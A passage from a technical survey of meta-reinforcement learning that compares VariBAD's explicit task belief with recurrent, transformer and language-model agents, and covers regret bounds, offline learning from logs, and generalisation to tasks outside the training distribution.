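On the harder pick-and-place task, VariBAD only matched PEARL. The scores for the other three agents come from the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark, so they may reflect differences in code, tuning and training budget as well as in method.

RL²'s score of 45% on the reaching task is suspiciously low. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) points out that Meta-World's dense rewards reveal the hidden goal within a short history. An agent that still misses more than half of the goals in its tenth episode has probably not learned to control the arm well or to use its memory. VariBAD's perfect score shows that its training worked, but the gap between the two scores does not measure the benefit of an explicit belief.

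### Recurrent agents with better tuning

Rakelly and colleagues noticed in 2019 that RL² performed much better in their tests than in earlier publications, and thought that PPO and better settings might explain the improvement. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov argue more generally that recurrent agents had lost many comparisons because they were poorly implemented.

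Their agent learns from reward alone and has no decoder. The policy and the critic have separate recurrent networks, which read past observations, actions, rewards and episode endings. They trained it with either TD3 or SAC, off-policy algorithms that reuse old data, and also tuned the length of the training histories.

The policy and the critic needed separate recurrent networks. When they shared one, the agent failed to learn either of two simple test problems. Their gradients differed greatly in size, so the critic's may have overwhelmed the policy's. VariBAD avoids this conflict by not backpropagating either gradient into its encoder.

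Ni and colleagues compared their agent with two versions of VariBAD, the original one trained with PPO and an off-policy one by Dorfman and colleagues:

| Environment | Version of VariBAD | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Circle | Off-policy | Recurrent |
| Wind | Off-policy | Recurrent |
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | PPO | Recurrent |
| Ant, forwards or backwards | PPO | VariBAD |
| Humanoid, forwards or backwards | PPO | VariBAD |

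The recurrent agent's two losses, on the ant and humanoid tasks, may have little to do with beliefs, because off-policy algorithms tend to do worse than PPO there even when the agent knows the task. Its win on the cheetah task may also have little to do with beliefs, since that result also compares an off-policy algorithm with PPO. Semi-Circle and Wind are the fairer tests because both agents reuse old data, and the recurrent agent, which keeps no explicit belief, won both.

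### Recurrent hypernetworks

In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) argue that this evidence is inconclusive because Ni and colleagues tested only one specialised meta-learning method and spent extra computation on tuning the recurrent agent. They tune all agents in the same way, with five learning rates and three training runs for each, and choose the remaining settings to favour agents with explicit task inference.

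Their agent also learns from reward alone, but its memory has a different role. In a standard recurrent agent, the memory is an input to a fixed policy network. Here a second network, the hypernetwork, turns the memory $h_t$ into the weights $\varphi_t$ of the policy itself:

$$\varphi_t = g_\theta(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\varphi_t}(\,\cdot \mid s_t).$$

A new observation can therefore change the agent's whole mapping from states to actions. At the start of training, the hypernetwork produces the same weights for every history, which keeps early learning stable.

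The study mainly compared the recurrent hypernetwork with a version of VariBAD that also had a hypernetwork, so the hypernetwork alone cannot explain a difference between the two. It also included agents trained on task labels. On three versions of the 5 by 5 gridworld, the recurrent hypernetwork learned fastest and reached the highest return. One version was meant to put it at a disadvantage by showing the goal only at the first step of each episode. An agent trained on reward alone has to discover that remembering the goal will increase its later reward, whereas a task-inference loss directly rewards storing this information.

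The recurrent hypernetwork beat all other agents by a wide margin on the cheetah and ant tasks with two directions, but only narrowly when the cheetah had to match a speed. On the walker, whose tasks differ in 65 physical parameters, it did about as well as the agents with task inference.

Beck and colleagues also tested long-term memory in Minecraft. The agent sees a red or green signal, passes through 16 rooms and must then turn left or right according to its color. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to adapt reliably within two episodes. VariBAD with a hypernetwork learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably make the correct final turn.

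On ML10, a Meta-World benchmark with ten kinds of training task, the recurrent hypernetwork had a success rate of 17.2% on the test tasks, and VariBAD with a hypernetwork had 13.9%. Chance could easily explain this difference, because three runs of that VariBAD agent in a repeat of an earlier experiment had returns of 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9.

Part of the hypernetwork's improvement over RL² came from giving the policy direct access to the current state. The standard recurrent agent in this study receives the state only through its memory, whereas VariBAD's policy also receives it directly. When Beck and colleagues added this direct input to the recurrent agent, it matched the hypernetwork on the ant and on the cheetah's speed task, though the hypernetwork was still better elsewhere. Some of the apparent benefit of an explicit belief in comparisons with RL² may therefore come from the direct input.

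This is the strongest evidence against the need for an explicit belief, because the methods were tuned equally and VariBAD had the same kind of policy network. Its main weakness is the small number of runs, three per setting and four in Minecraft. The error bars are 68% intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals. The wide margins on the two-direction tasks are more convincing than the small differences.

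### Transformers with long memories

A recurrent network must select what to keep in its hidden state at each step, perhaps long before the information becomes useful. A transformer can instead retrieve information from the history when it becomes relevant. VariBAD's decoder helps with this difficulty by training the encoder at every step to keep whatever helps predict the whole trajectory.

Grigsby and colleagues' AMAGO is a transformer agent trained off-policy on reward, usually with the entire run in its memory. Its policy and critic share one transformer, which had been unstable in earlier attempts, so AMAGO prevents the policy's objective from altering the critic and modifies the transformer to stop its attention from collapsing. It also learns values for several discount factors at once, which provides a training signal on both short and long timescales.

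In a maze where the last decision depends on a cue from the first step, AMAGO learned the optimal policy for runs of up to 10,000 steps, the longest that fitted in the graphics card's memory. On nine memory-intensive problems from the POPGym benchmark, it averaged a normalised score of 0.999, compared with 0.19 for a recurrent agent.

These problems show the value of long recall but do not include a comparison with VariBAD. Grigsby and colleagues do compare AMAGO with VariBAD on the cheetah's speed task, over three episodes, but a few steps of history are enough for that task, and they describe performance on it as saturated. AMAGO's good result shows that its long memory does no harm there, not that it can replace an explicit belief where exploration is difficult. On some Meta-World tasks, longer memories slightly lowered success in new tasks, possibly through overfitting.

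In theory, a correct belief makes a long memory unnecessary. A transformer has an advantage when a learned summary has lost important information, because it may recover that information from the original observation, which VariBAD's policy cannot do.

*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. When an agent trains on many kinds of task, those with large returns can dominate learning. If the critic's estimates are 10% off on two tasks with returns of about 1,000 and 10, the squared errors are about 10,000 and 1. AMAGO-2 replaces the squared-error loss with a classification loss that depends much less on scale, and trains the policy to imitate past actions that the critic rates above average.

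On the 45 kinds of training task in Meta-World's ML45, this agent's success rate was more than double that of the benchmark's original RL² result after 100 million steps, and still 1.4 times as high after 400 million. Part of the gain comes from the new losses, since the same transformer with standard losses did worse. The result suggests that inference is not the main difficulty in ML45. An agent can often tell immediately whether its task is to open a door or pick up an object, and a better belief about the task would not correct the imbalance between the two tasks' losses.

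### What a memory does not replace

These studies mostly compare returns over a fixed number of episodes. The advantage of an explicit belief is clearer in some of its other uses.

VariBAD and recurrent agents without an explicit belief can differ in how stable they are in runs longer than those used in training. In the semicircle task, VariBAD remained stable for ten times as many episodes as in training, while RL² fluctuated. The same difference appeared in the gridworld. VariBAD's KL term may help, because it penalises changes to the belief unless better predictions justify them. Transformers face a similar risk, since Grigsby and colleagues note that sequences longer than those in training lead to unfamiliar behaviour. But agents without an explicit belief can still be stable, as the recurrent agents of Mikulik and colleagues showed.

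A designer can also read VariBAD's belief through its decoder, as in the gridworld maps of likely goal positions. A transformer's attention shows which past steps influence a decision, but not how probable each task is. For small problems, researchers can translate an agent's memory into the exact belief, but in the oracle bandit this worked much better for the predictive agent than for RL². An explicit belief is easier to inspect, but its probabilities may still be wrong, as the encoder's bias towards certain tasks showed.

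The third use is to compute exploration bonuses. On HyperX's sparse cheetah task, the novelty bonus worked about as well with RL²'s memory as with VariBAD's belief, so the belief vector is not decisive here. However, RL² cannot compute the bonus for reconstruction error because it has no decoder.

AMAGO handles sparse rewards without exploration bonuses by relabelling past runs with a different instruction. If the agent was told to reach one place in a maze but reached another, training can treat the run as a success for the second place. This relabelling was crucial in a 30 by 30 maze. The method relies on instructions that the agent can see. A hidden goal like the one in the corridor is a different problem, because the agent has to discover what the task rewards.

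### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents without an explicit belief have more elaborate memories than RL². METTA, which Najar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains everything on reward with PPO, but part of its memory is a small model that keeps learning during the task. After each step, the agent updates the model's parameters $\mathcal{M}$ by

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \big\|^2,$$

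where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned representations of the latest step and $\eta_t$ is a learned step size. The memory thus learns to associate one with the other. This resembles VariBAD's decoder in that prediction shapes what the agent remembers. But METTA predicts its own representations of the present rather than future rewards, so the result is not a belief about the task.

METTA attends only to its summaries of earlier episodes. In a run of ten 200-step episodes, a transformer that attends to every earlier step makes about two million comparisons per layer. METTA makes 9,000 comparisons with earlier episodes, plus one memory update per step and layer. VariBAD's encoder makes no such comparisons, but it cannot recover information it leaves out of its memory.

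Najar and colleagues compared METTA with RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD, AMAGO and two other transformer agents, running each method five times and evaluating them all in the same way. They report that METTA adapted better on locomotion, robot-arm and maze tasks. On the cheetah speed task, METTA had high returns from the first episode. A shared evaluation is better than using scores from other papers, but the baselines kept the default settings from their published code, and Rimon and colleagues found that VariBAD is sensitive to its settings.

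Researchers have also begun to train language-model agents in this way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer and places it in the same family as RL², because the agent adapts using its history, without changing its weights. The agent has up to three attempts at a problem. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

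Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, whereas LaMer also credits an attempt for later success. With the default discount of 0.6 per attempt, success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Consider two strategies:

| Strategy | Chance of success per attempt | Value, discount 0.6 | Value, discount 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a mediocre plan | 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
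| Explore first | 0%, 90%, 90% | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Training on single attempts would always favour the mediocre plan. LaMer's objective favours exploration at the default discount but not at 0.3, so the discount acts much like the horizon $H^+$ in a BAMDP.

Jiang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per update for both. LaMer's success rate was higher by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained little from further attempts. For one such method, success on the shopping site rose from 67.6% after one attempt to 69.1% after three.

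The Sokoban result is hard to describe as task inference. The agent can see the whole puzzle, so a belief about hidden features of the task would add little. After a failed attempt, the agent mostly learns that its plan does not work. In Minesweeper, by contrast, the mines are hidden, so the agent has to infer the task.

A person can read LaMer's reflections without a decoder, which also weakens the argument that only an explicit belief is readable. But LaMer trains them on the reward from the next attempt, which does not require them to describe the agent's uncertainty accurately. The study shows that training across attempts can teach a language model to explore. It does not show whether a learned belief would improve exploration further, because it does not compare LaMer with an agent that keeps an explicit belief.

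## Few training tasks, recorded data and unfamiliar tasks

A policy is Bayes-optimal only for a particular task distribution. Standard meta-training draws new tasks from that distribution for every batch, so the agent eventually practices on every kind of task it will meet. A designer may instead have only a few training tasks or only recordings of other agents, or may need the agent to handle tasks outside the distribution.

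Suppose the designer has four training tasks in the corridor, each with its goal set by a coin flip. With probability 1/8, all four have the goal on the same side, say the right. The best policy for these tasks walks right and stays there. If a new task has its goal on the left, the agent reaches the right end and finds no goal there. This never happened in training, so training doesn't determine what the agent does next. If it stays, its average return over both goals is 3.5 instead of 5.

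### How many tasks are enough

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies a designer who has $N$ tasks drawn independently from the task distribution and can practice in each without limit. The paper uses costs instead of rewards and measures a policy by its regret $\mathcal{R}_T$, the expected extra cost over $T$ steps compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. If each step costs at most $C_{\max}$, the regret cannot exceed $C_{\max}T$.

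With finitely many states, actions and costs, the number of deterministic history-dependent policies, $|\Pi|$, is also finite. A standard counting argument then bounds the regret of the policy that does best on the $N$ training tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{R}_T \leq C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad |\Pi| \approx |A|^{(|S||A||C|)^T},$$

where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of states, actions and possible costs. Since $\ln|\Pi|$ grows exponentially with the horizon, so does the number of tasks that this bound requires.

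Tamar and colleagues prove that no bound can avoid this without further assumptions. In their counterexample, each task has its own binary code of $T$ digits. At every step, the agent moves to one of two states, and that state usually matches the next digit of the code. The only cost comes at the end and depends on the last action. There are $2^T$ codes, and if all are equally likely, even $2^T$ random draws miss about 37% of them. An agent that meets one of the missed codes can only treat it as a noisy copy of a training code, so it may choose the wrong last action.

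Their remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty with weight $\lambda$ on the action probabilities. The penalty is smallest when the policy chooses all actions equally often. It makes the policy less decisive but also more stable, so that removing one training task changes the policy only slightly. In simplified form, let $d$ be the distance between the best policy for all $N$ tasks and the best policy without one of them. Moving a distance $d$ away from the optimum raises the regularised loss by at least $\lambda d^2$. The second policy is already optimal for the remaining tasks, so the increase must come from the removed task, which contributes only $1/N$ of the loss. If $\beta$ limits how fast one task's loss changes with the policy, then

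$$\lambda d^2 \leq \frac{\beta d}{N}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d \leq \frac{\beta}{\lambda N}.$$

A policy that hardly depends on any single training task should also do about as well on a new one. For a finite set of possible tasks, the resulting bound is, apart from exponentially small terms,

$$\mathcal{R}_T \leq 2\lambda T + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2T^2}{2N\delta} + \frac{24\,C_{\max}^3T^3|A|}{\delta\,\lambda N P_{\min}}},$$

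where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest task. The first term is the price of the penalty and the second the price of having few tasks. Setting $\lambda = N^{-1/3}$ makes both shrink to zero as $N$ grows, and the horizon no longer appears in an exponent.

For an infinite set of tasks, the guarantee also requires that no history be more than $D$ times as likely in one task as in another under the same policy. The corridor violates this condition because a reward on cell 2 is possible in one task and impossible in the other. Adding a little noise to every transition makes $D$ finite, but $D$ can still grow exponentially with $T$. All these results assume an exactly optimal regularised policy, and Tamar and colleagues describe finding one as intractable even for medium-sized problems.

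### Estimating the task distribution

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, regularise the task distribution instead of the policy. They describe each task by a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, such as the position of the goal, and let $f$ be the true density of these vectors. Kernel density estimation approximates $f$ by placing a small Gaussian of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training tasks and averaging them:

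$$\hat{f}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(\theta;\, \theta_i,\, h^2 I).$$

The estimate gives some probability to tasks near the training tasks as well. The designer then trains a Bayes-optimal policy for $\hat{f}$, and its regret under the true density satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_T \leq 2C_{\max}T \int |f(\theta) - \hat{f}(\theta)|\, d\theta.$$

Replacing $f$ with $\hat{f}$ changes any policy's expected cost by at most $C_{\max}T$ times the integral. The learned policy is the best one under $\hat{f}$, so its expected cost under $f$ is at most twice this amount above that of the best policy under $f$.

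Combining this with known error bounds for density estimation gives, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

$$\mathcal{R}_T \leq 2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta|\,C_d \left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the space of task vectors, $\alpha$ (at most 1) measures how smooth $f$ is, and $C_d$ depends on the dimension and smoothness but not on $n$. The horizon now enters only as a factor, but the bound shrinks more slowly with $n$ as the dimension $d$ grows. With $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks if $d = 1$ and 128 times as many if $d = 5$. Describing each corridor task by a full table of transition and cost probabilities would take 105 dimensions.

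But many task distributions vary in only a few ways, so Rimon and colleagues also analyse a version that first uses principal component analysis to project the tasks onto their $d'$ main directions of variation. The exponent then depends on $d'$ instead of $d$, but the projection adds an error term for whatever it loses.

If the set of possible tasks is finite, the designer can estimate the distribution by counting how often each task occurs. The eight-step corridor can then be used to compare all three approaches. The table shows roughly how many training tasks are needed for each bound to fall below 8, the worst possible regret, with at least 90% confidence.

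| Basis of the bound | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Counting policies | 1.4 trillion |
| Regularised policy, $\lambda = N^{-1/3}$ | 1.3 million |
| Estimated task distribution | 50 |

Even the last bound is pessimistic. Any sample that includes both goals leads to a Bayes-optimal policy, and a sample of ten tasks includes both with probability 99.8%. The bounds are more useful for showing what makes a task distribution hard to learn than for choosing the number of training tasks.

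Rimon and colleagues built VariBAD Dream to test the idea on a learned belief. VariBAD is not given the task vectors, so they use the encoder's output at the end of a run instead, when little uncertainty remains. They estimate the density of these latent vectors, sample new ones from it and use VariBAD's decoder to generate the rewards. They then train the policy on these "dream environments" alongside the real tasks.

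They trained VariBAD with and without dreams on fixed sets of goals on a semicircle, with 15 runs per setting, and tested both versions on 50 new goals. With 10 training goals, both versions failed. With 20 or 30, the dreams improved average returns modestly. With 40, VariBAD was already close to optimal without dreams.

The gaps between training goals may explain this pattern. On a semicircle of radius 1, the widest gap averages about 0.86 with 10 random goals and 0.33 with 40. If the agent is rewarded within 0.2 of the goal, as in the usual version of this task, a new goal in the middle of the wider gap is more than 0.2 from every training goal, while one in the middle of the narrower gap is close enough to a training goal that an agent going there would be rewarded.

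Rimon and colleagues also tried creating dreams from random weighted averages of real tasks' latent vectors, but this worked less well. They suggest this is because averages of goals on the arc would fall inside the semicircle, where there are no real goals.

### Learning from other agents' recordings

In some fields, such as robotics and healthcare, new trials are expensive but old records exist. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) assumes access to the training logs of many ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on its own task. The meta-agent has to learn to search for goals using only these logs, although most of them show agents going straight to goals they already know.

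Dorfman and colleagues replace VariBAD's PPO with algorithms that can learn from old data, DQN for discrete actions and SAC for continuous ones. These algorithms learn from single transitions, which must contain hyper-states. They therefore train the encoder and decoder first, then run the finished encoder over every recorded trajectory and attach the belief it produces to each state. The recorded rewards need no correction as long as the logs consist of complete trajectories from sampled tasks. Because the encoder no longer changes, the policy's inputs also don't drift as they do in the usual training loop.

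The same algorithm works with fresh data. On the gridworld, the semicircle and the cheetah's speed task, it reached similar final returns to the original VariBAD with much less data.

Recorded data create a more basic problem, which the corridor can illustrate. Suppose the log of the task with the goal on the right contains only walks to the right, and the log of the other task only walks to the left. The probability of a task $M$ given a recorded history is then

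$$p(M \mid \tau_{:t}) \propto p(M)\prod_{i<t} \pi_M(a_i \mid h_i)\; P_M(s_{i+1}, r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

where $\pi_M$ is the policy of the agent that trained on $M$. In ordinary meta-training, one policy acts in every task, so its factors cancel. Here they differ between tasks, and the first step to the right already identifies the task with certainty. An encoder trained on these logs can learn to infer the goal from the direction of movement. In a new task, however, the agent's own first step says nothing about the goal, and the correct belief is still ½.

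The encoder could also fit the logs without distinguishing the tasks, because a single task with rewards at both ends would explain every recorded trajectory. In either case, it never learns that an empty right end means the goal is on the left. The policy isn't trained to turn round either, because every walk to an end in the logs ends in a reward.

Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity. They prove that it does not arise if, for every pair of tasks, both logs contain the same state and action at which the two tasks differ. In the corridor, the logs would meet this condition if both included a step onto cell 2. Data with dense rewards usually meet it, because the tasks differ almost everywhere. Data with sparse rewards often do not, because each trained agent visits only its own goal.

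The condition guarantees that an encoder can distinguish the tasks, but the learned belief can still be wrong. For example, if 99% of walks in one log start to the right and 1% do in the other, both logs include a visit to cell 2, but a first step to the right shifts the recorded odds to 99 to 1 in favor of the first log.

The most general remedy, policy replaying, removes this correlation. For each training task, the designer repeatedly picks one of the trained agents at random and records it in that task. All tasks then share the same mixture of policies, so the task cannot be inferred from movement alone. However, this requires collecting new data.

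Reward relabelling achieves a similar effect with existing logs. It takes a trajectory from one task and replaces its rewards with those that another task would have given for the same movements. For example, a recorded walk to the right, relabelled for the task with the goal on the left, shows an agent reaching the right end and finding no reward. The method requires that the tasks differ only in their rewards, since otherwise the same actions would have led to different states, and that the designer know the reward rule of every training task.

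Dorfman and colleagues join several episodes, usually two, into one long run and replace either the first or the second half with relabelled episodes from another task's agent. In the corridor, such a run might contain a failed visit to the right end followed by a successful walk to the left. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses relabelling, but to learn more from each trajectory during ordinary meta-training with fresh data. It chooses the new task deliberately instead of at random, which worked better in its experiments.

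Dorfman and colleagues tested their complete method, BOReL, on seven problems with three runs each. Its agents learned to search along the semicircle in the first episode and walk directly to the goal in the second, although hardly any agents in the recorded data behaved this way. BOReL outperformed exact posterior sampling on the gridworld and PEARL on the other problems, even though PEARL could collect new data during training.

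The effects of removing relabelling or replaying matched the theory. Performance was poor on the gridworld, on the semicircle with a point or an ant-like robot, and in a round room with a hidden exit. These tasks differ only in places that most recorded agents do not share. Removal made little difference for the cheetah's speed task, a camera-guided arm and a point robot in varying wind, where almost every step reveals the task. On the semicircle without relabelling, the decoded belief placed the goal at the first point the agent reached on the arc.

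Relabelling cannot add movements that no recorded agent made. If all walks in the corridor start in the middle and end at a goal, no log shows how to get from one end to the other. This may be why the starting positions of the recorded agents mattered so much for the ant-like robot:

| Starting positions in the logs | BOReL | BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 | 176.0 |
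| Anywhere except on the semicircle | 102.8 | 116.6 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 | 112.4 |

CQL learns from recorded data and avoids overestimating the value of actions that rarely appear in it. It improved returns slightly, but varied starting positions helped far more.

### Tasks outside the distribution

Zintgraf and colleagues predicted two ways VariBAD could fail on tasks unlike those in training. The encoder may infer the wrong belief, and the policy may be unable to interpret a belief it did not encounter in training.

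Suppose the corridor's goal is on cell −1. A trained agent that has found the right end empty walks left and receives a reward one cell earlier than in any training task. Its encoder has not learned to represent this goal, so the belief may still place the goal on cell −2. Even if the belief represented the new goal, the policy was never trained to stop there. An exact Bayesian agent could not represent this goal either. Both of its candidate tasks give zero probability to a reward on cell −1, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

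The regret bound for estimated task distributions gives no useful guarantee when the training distribution $\hat{f}$ and the test distribution $f$ share no tasks. The integral then equals 2 and the bound is $4C_{\max}T$, four times the worst possible regret. A useful guarantee needs an assumption about how new tasks resemble old ones. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds for mismatched distributions and for training on a broad distribution before testing on a narrow one. The algorithm it analyses adapts by gradient steps and does not maintain a learned belief.

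A practical approach is to train on imagined tasks. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, run 14 copies of the environment with real tasks and 2 with imaginary ones. They combine the latent vectors $m^{(i)}$ of the $n$ real tasks into

$$\hat{m} = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha^{(i)} m^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha \sim \beta\cdot\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1) - \frac{\beta - 1}{n}.$$

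The Dirichlet distribution produces random positive weights that add up to 1, and the corrected $\alpha^{(i)}$ also add up to 1. A VariBAD-style decoder turns $\hat{m}$ into rewards, while the agent still moves in a real training environment. With two real tasks coded as −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$ interpolates between them, while $\beta = 2$ also goes beyond them, producing codes from −2 to 2.

This plan initially failed because the decoder predicted no reward in cells that had never held a goal in training, whatever the latent vector was. Lee and Chung therefore randomly hide the decoder's state and action inputs during training, which forces it to rely on the latent vector.

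The experiments with the LDM agent used eight runs on a larger gridworld with 18 training goals and 27 different test goals. LDM, VariBAD and RL² all learned to perform optimally on the training goals. On the test goals, LDM reached an average of 19 out of 27, while VariBAD failed on most. RL² did well on the test goals early in training but got worse as it specialised in the training goals. LDM first searched the cells where training goals had been, then the others.

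LDM also had higher returns than the other agents on three simulated-robot problems with separate training and test tasks. In one, an ant-like robot trained to run in four directions at right angles and was then tested on running diagonally. A version of VariBAD that also trained on the test tasks did even better on all three, so VariBAD's inference works for these tasks when training includes them.

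Imagined tasks in effect widen the agent's prior, and the designer sets how wide it is through $\beta$. When Lee and Chung increased $\beta$ on another gridworld, returns rose for goals beyond the training goals but fell for goals between them. The designer therefore needs some idea of where the new tasks will lie to choose $\beta$ well.

Averaging works only if tasks differ in quantities such as position or speed. There is no obvious halfway point between picking up an object and sweeping it into a hole. *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (Lee, Cho and Sung, 2023) instead represents each task as a mixture of learned subtasks. Ideally, "pick and place" would be half gripping and half placing, and "sweep into" half gripping and half pushing. The encoder outputs the subtask proportions and a Gaussian belief, and the policy receives both.

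Some meta-training runs are virtual. In these runs, the method draws random subtask proportions, which may not match any real task, and the decoder generates the rewards. The arm still moves in a real training environment, so virtual runs can produce new combinations of rewards but no new objects or physics.

This agent succeeded 33.4% of the time on Meta-World's ML10 and 31.2% on ML45 when tested on kinds of tasks not used in training. Lee and colleagues report that these rates are about 1.7 and 1.3 times the previous best. The agent still fails about two thirds of the time, so recombining subtasks solves only part of the problem.

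Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that VariBAD is unreliable outside its training distribution. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* compares published results on unfamiliar simulated-robot tasks, where VariBAD's total rewards ranged from −100 to −300, while TrMRL, a transformer agent, stayed around −100. The survey attributes the difference to instability in VariBAD, although VariBAD's belief had been stable in long runs on familiar tasks.

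*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) examines the latent vectors and finds evidence of the first predicted failure. VariBAD and LDM separate the training tasks, but they scatter unfamiliar tasks across the latent space or arrange them in ways that do not match the angles of their goals. LDM's averages may therefore differ from the codes that its encoder assigns to real tasks between the training tasks. The paper's agent also trains on virtual tasks, but it learns a latent space that reflects how tasks are related, and it adapted better to unfamiliar tasks on both simulated robots and Meta-World.

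## Exact inference, other encoders and planning with the belief

VariBAD approximates the posterior over tasks, trains its encoder by reconstructing trajectories, and acts without looking ahead. Later researchers have replaced each of these parts.

### An exact update in a linear model

VariBAD needs the ELBO because its decoder is a neural network that takes $m$ as an input, which leaves no closed form for the integral over $m$. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, avoid the problem by restricting how a task can affect the model. In their agent, GLiBRL, a neural network $\phi$ turns each step into a list of features, and the reward is linear in those features:

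$$r = \phi(s, a, s')^\top w + \text{noise}.$$

All tasks share the network $\phi$, and each has its own weights $w$. The next state follows the same kind of rule, with separate features and weights.

The approach of You and Kurniawati is meant to avoid three known faults of variational training: the gradient estimates are noisy, the encoder may fall short of the best available approximation, and the encoder's output may stop depending on the data.

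GLiBRL starts from a Normal-Wishart prior. This combines a Gaussian over the weights with a Wishart distribution over the precision of the noise, which is one divided by its variance. With a single feature $x$, four numbers describe the belief, and a step with reward $r$ changes them as follows:

$$\Xi' = \Xi + x^2, \qquad M' = \frac{\Xi M + x r}{\Xi'}, \qquad \Omega' = \Omega + r^2 + \Xi M^2 - \Xi' M'^2, \qquad \nu' = \nu + 1.$$

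$M$ is the estimate of the weight, $\Xi$ measures the evidence behind it, and $\Omega/\nu$ is roughly the estimated variance of the noise.

Take the cheetah that must run left or right. Let $x$ be its speed to the right and let the reward be $w x$, with $w = -1$ because the correct direction is left. The cheetah first runs right at speed 2 and gets −2, then runs left at speed 2 and gets 2. With the starting values from You and Kurniawati's settings, the belief changes like this:

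| | $M$ | $\Xi$ | $\Omega$ | $\nu$ | Uncertainty about $w$, $\sqrt{\Omega/(\nu\Xi)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| After running right | −0.80 | 5 | 1.80 | 3 | 0.35 |
| After running left | −0.89 | 9 | 1.89 | 4 | 0.23 |

The last row would be the same if the two steps were swapped. GLiBRL can therefore compute its belief from stored transitions drawn at random, which suits off-policy algorithms. PEARL's product of Gaussians also ignores order, but You and Kurniawati point out that the correct factor for one transition depends on how many others there are, so PEARL's encoder has no fixed target to learn. Uninformative steps are also easier to handle in GLiBRL, since a step at speed zero leaves $M$ and $\Xi$ unchanged, although it still affects the noise estimate.

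With multiple features, $\Xi$ is a matrix. Each new step changes its inverse by a simple correction, so the agent never inverts the whole matrix while acting. The computation per step grows with the square of the number of features. For the 256 reward features used on Meta-World, the matrix has about 65,000 entries to process at each step.

The update is exact only for the linear model. In the example, the weight is either 1 or −1, so an agent that knew this would be certain of its value after one noise-free reward. GLiBRL's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and its estimate after one reward is −0.80.

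Learned features can reduce this mismatch. GLiBRL trains $\phi$ to maximise the probability of the observed data with the weights and noise integrated out, which now has a closed form. For one reward feature it is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \Xi' + \nu' \ln(\Omega'/2)\big].$$

After the cheetah's two steps, speed to the right scores −0.98 as a feature. Speed without direction scores −4.11 because it equals 2 at both steps and so cannot explain their opposite rewards. A further penalty on large features limits overfitting. GLiBRL's posterior depends only on steps the agent has already taken, so it avoids the distortion that decoding future steps causes in VariBAD.

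### A policy that sees only the means

GLiBRL computes its uncertainty exactly but does not pass it to the policy, which receives the posterior means divided by their overall length. In the cheetah example, the policy's reward input is 0 at the start and about −1 after either step. This input is sufficient in that example because 0 indicates that the direction is still unknown, and a single reward reveals it.

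It is not enough in the corridor. Suppose each cell has its own feature, so that the weights are the rewards of the five cells. The agent walks to the right end and finds no reward. The evidence $\Xi$ for that cell rises from 1 to 2, but $M' = (\Xi M + xr)/\Xi'$ stays at zero because both $M$ and $r$ are zero. When the agent steps back to cell 1, its policy receives the same reward input as on the way out, so the agent cannot tell from that input that it should keep going left.

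Other features do not help, because a prior mean of zero and rewards of zero always give a posterior mean of zero. The means for the transition model may indicate where the agent has been, but GLiBRL does not infer transitions in its locomotion experiments. A small penalty on empty cells, as in VariBAD's gridworld, would also make visits change the posterior mean. The most direct remedy is to give the policy the covariances as well, but You and Kurniawati found that this made training highly unstable and left it to future work.

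### GLiBRL's benchmark results

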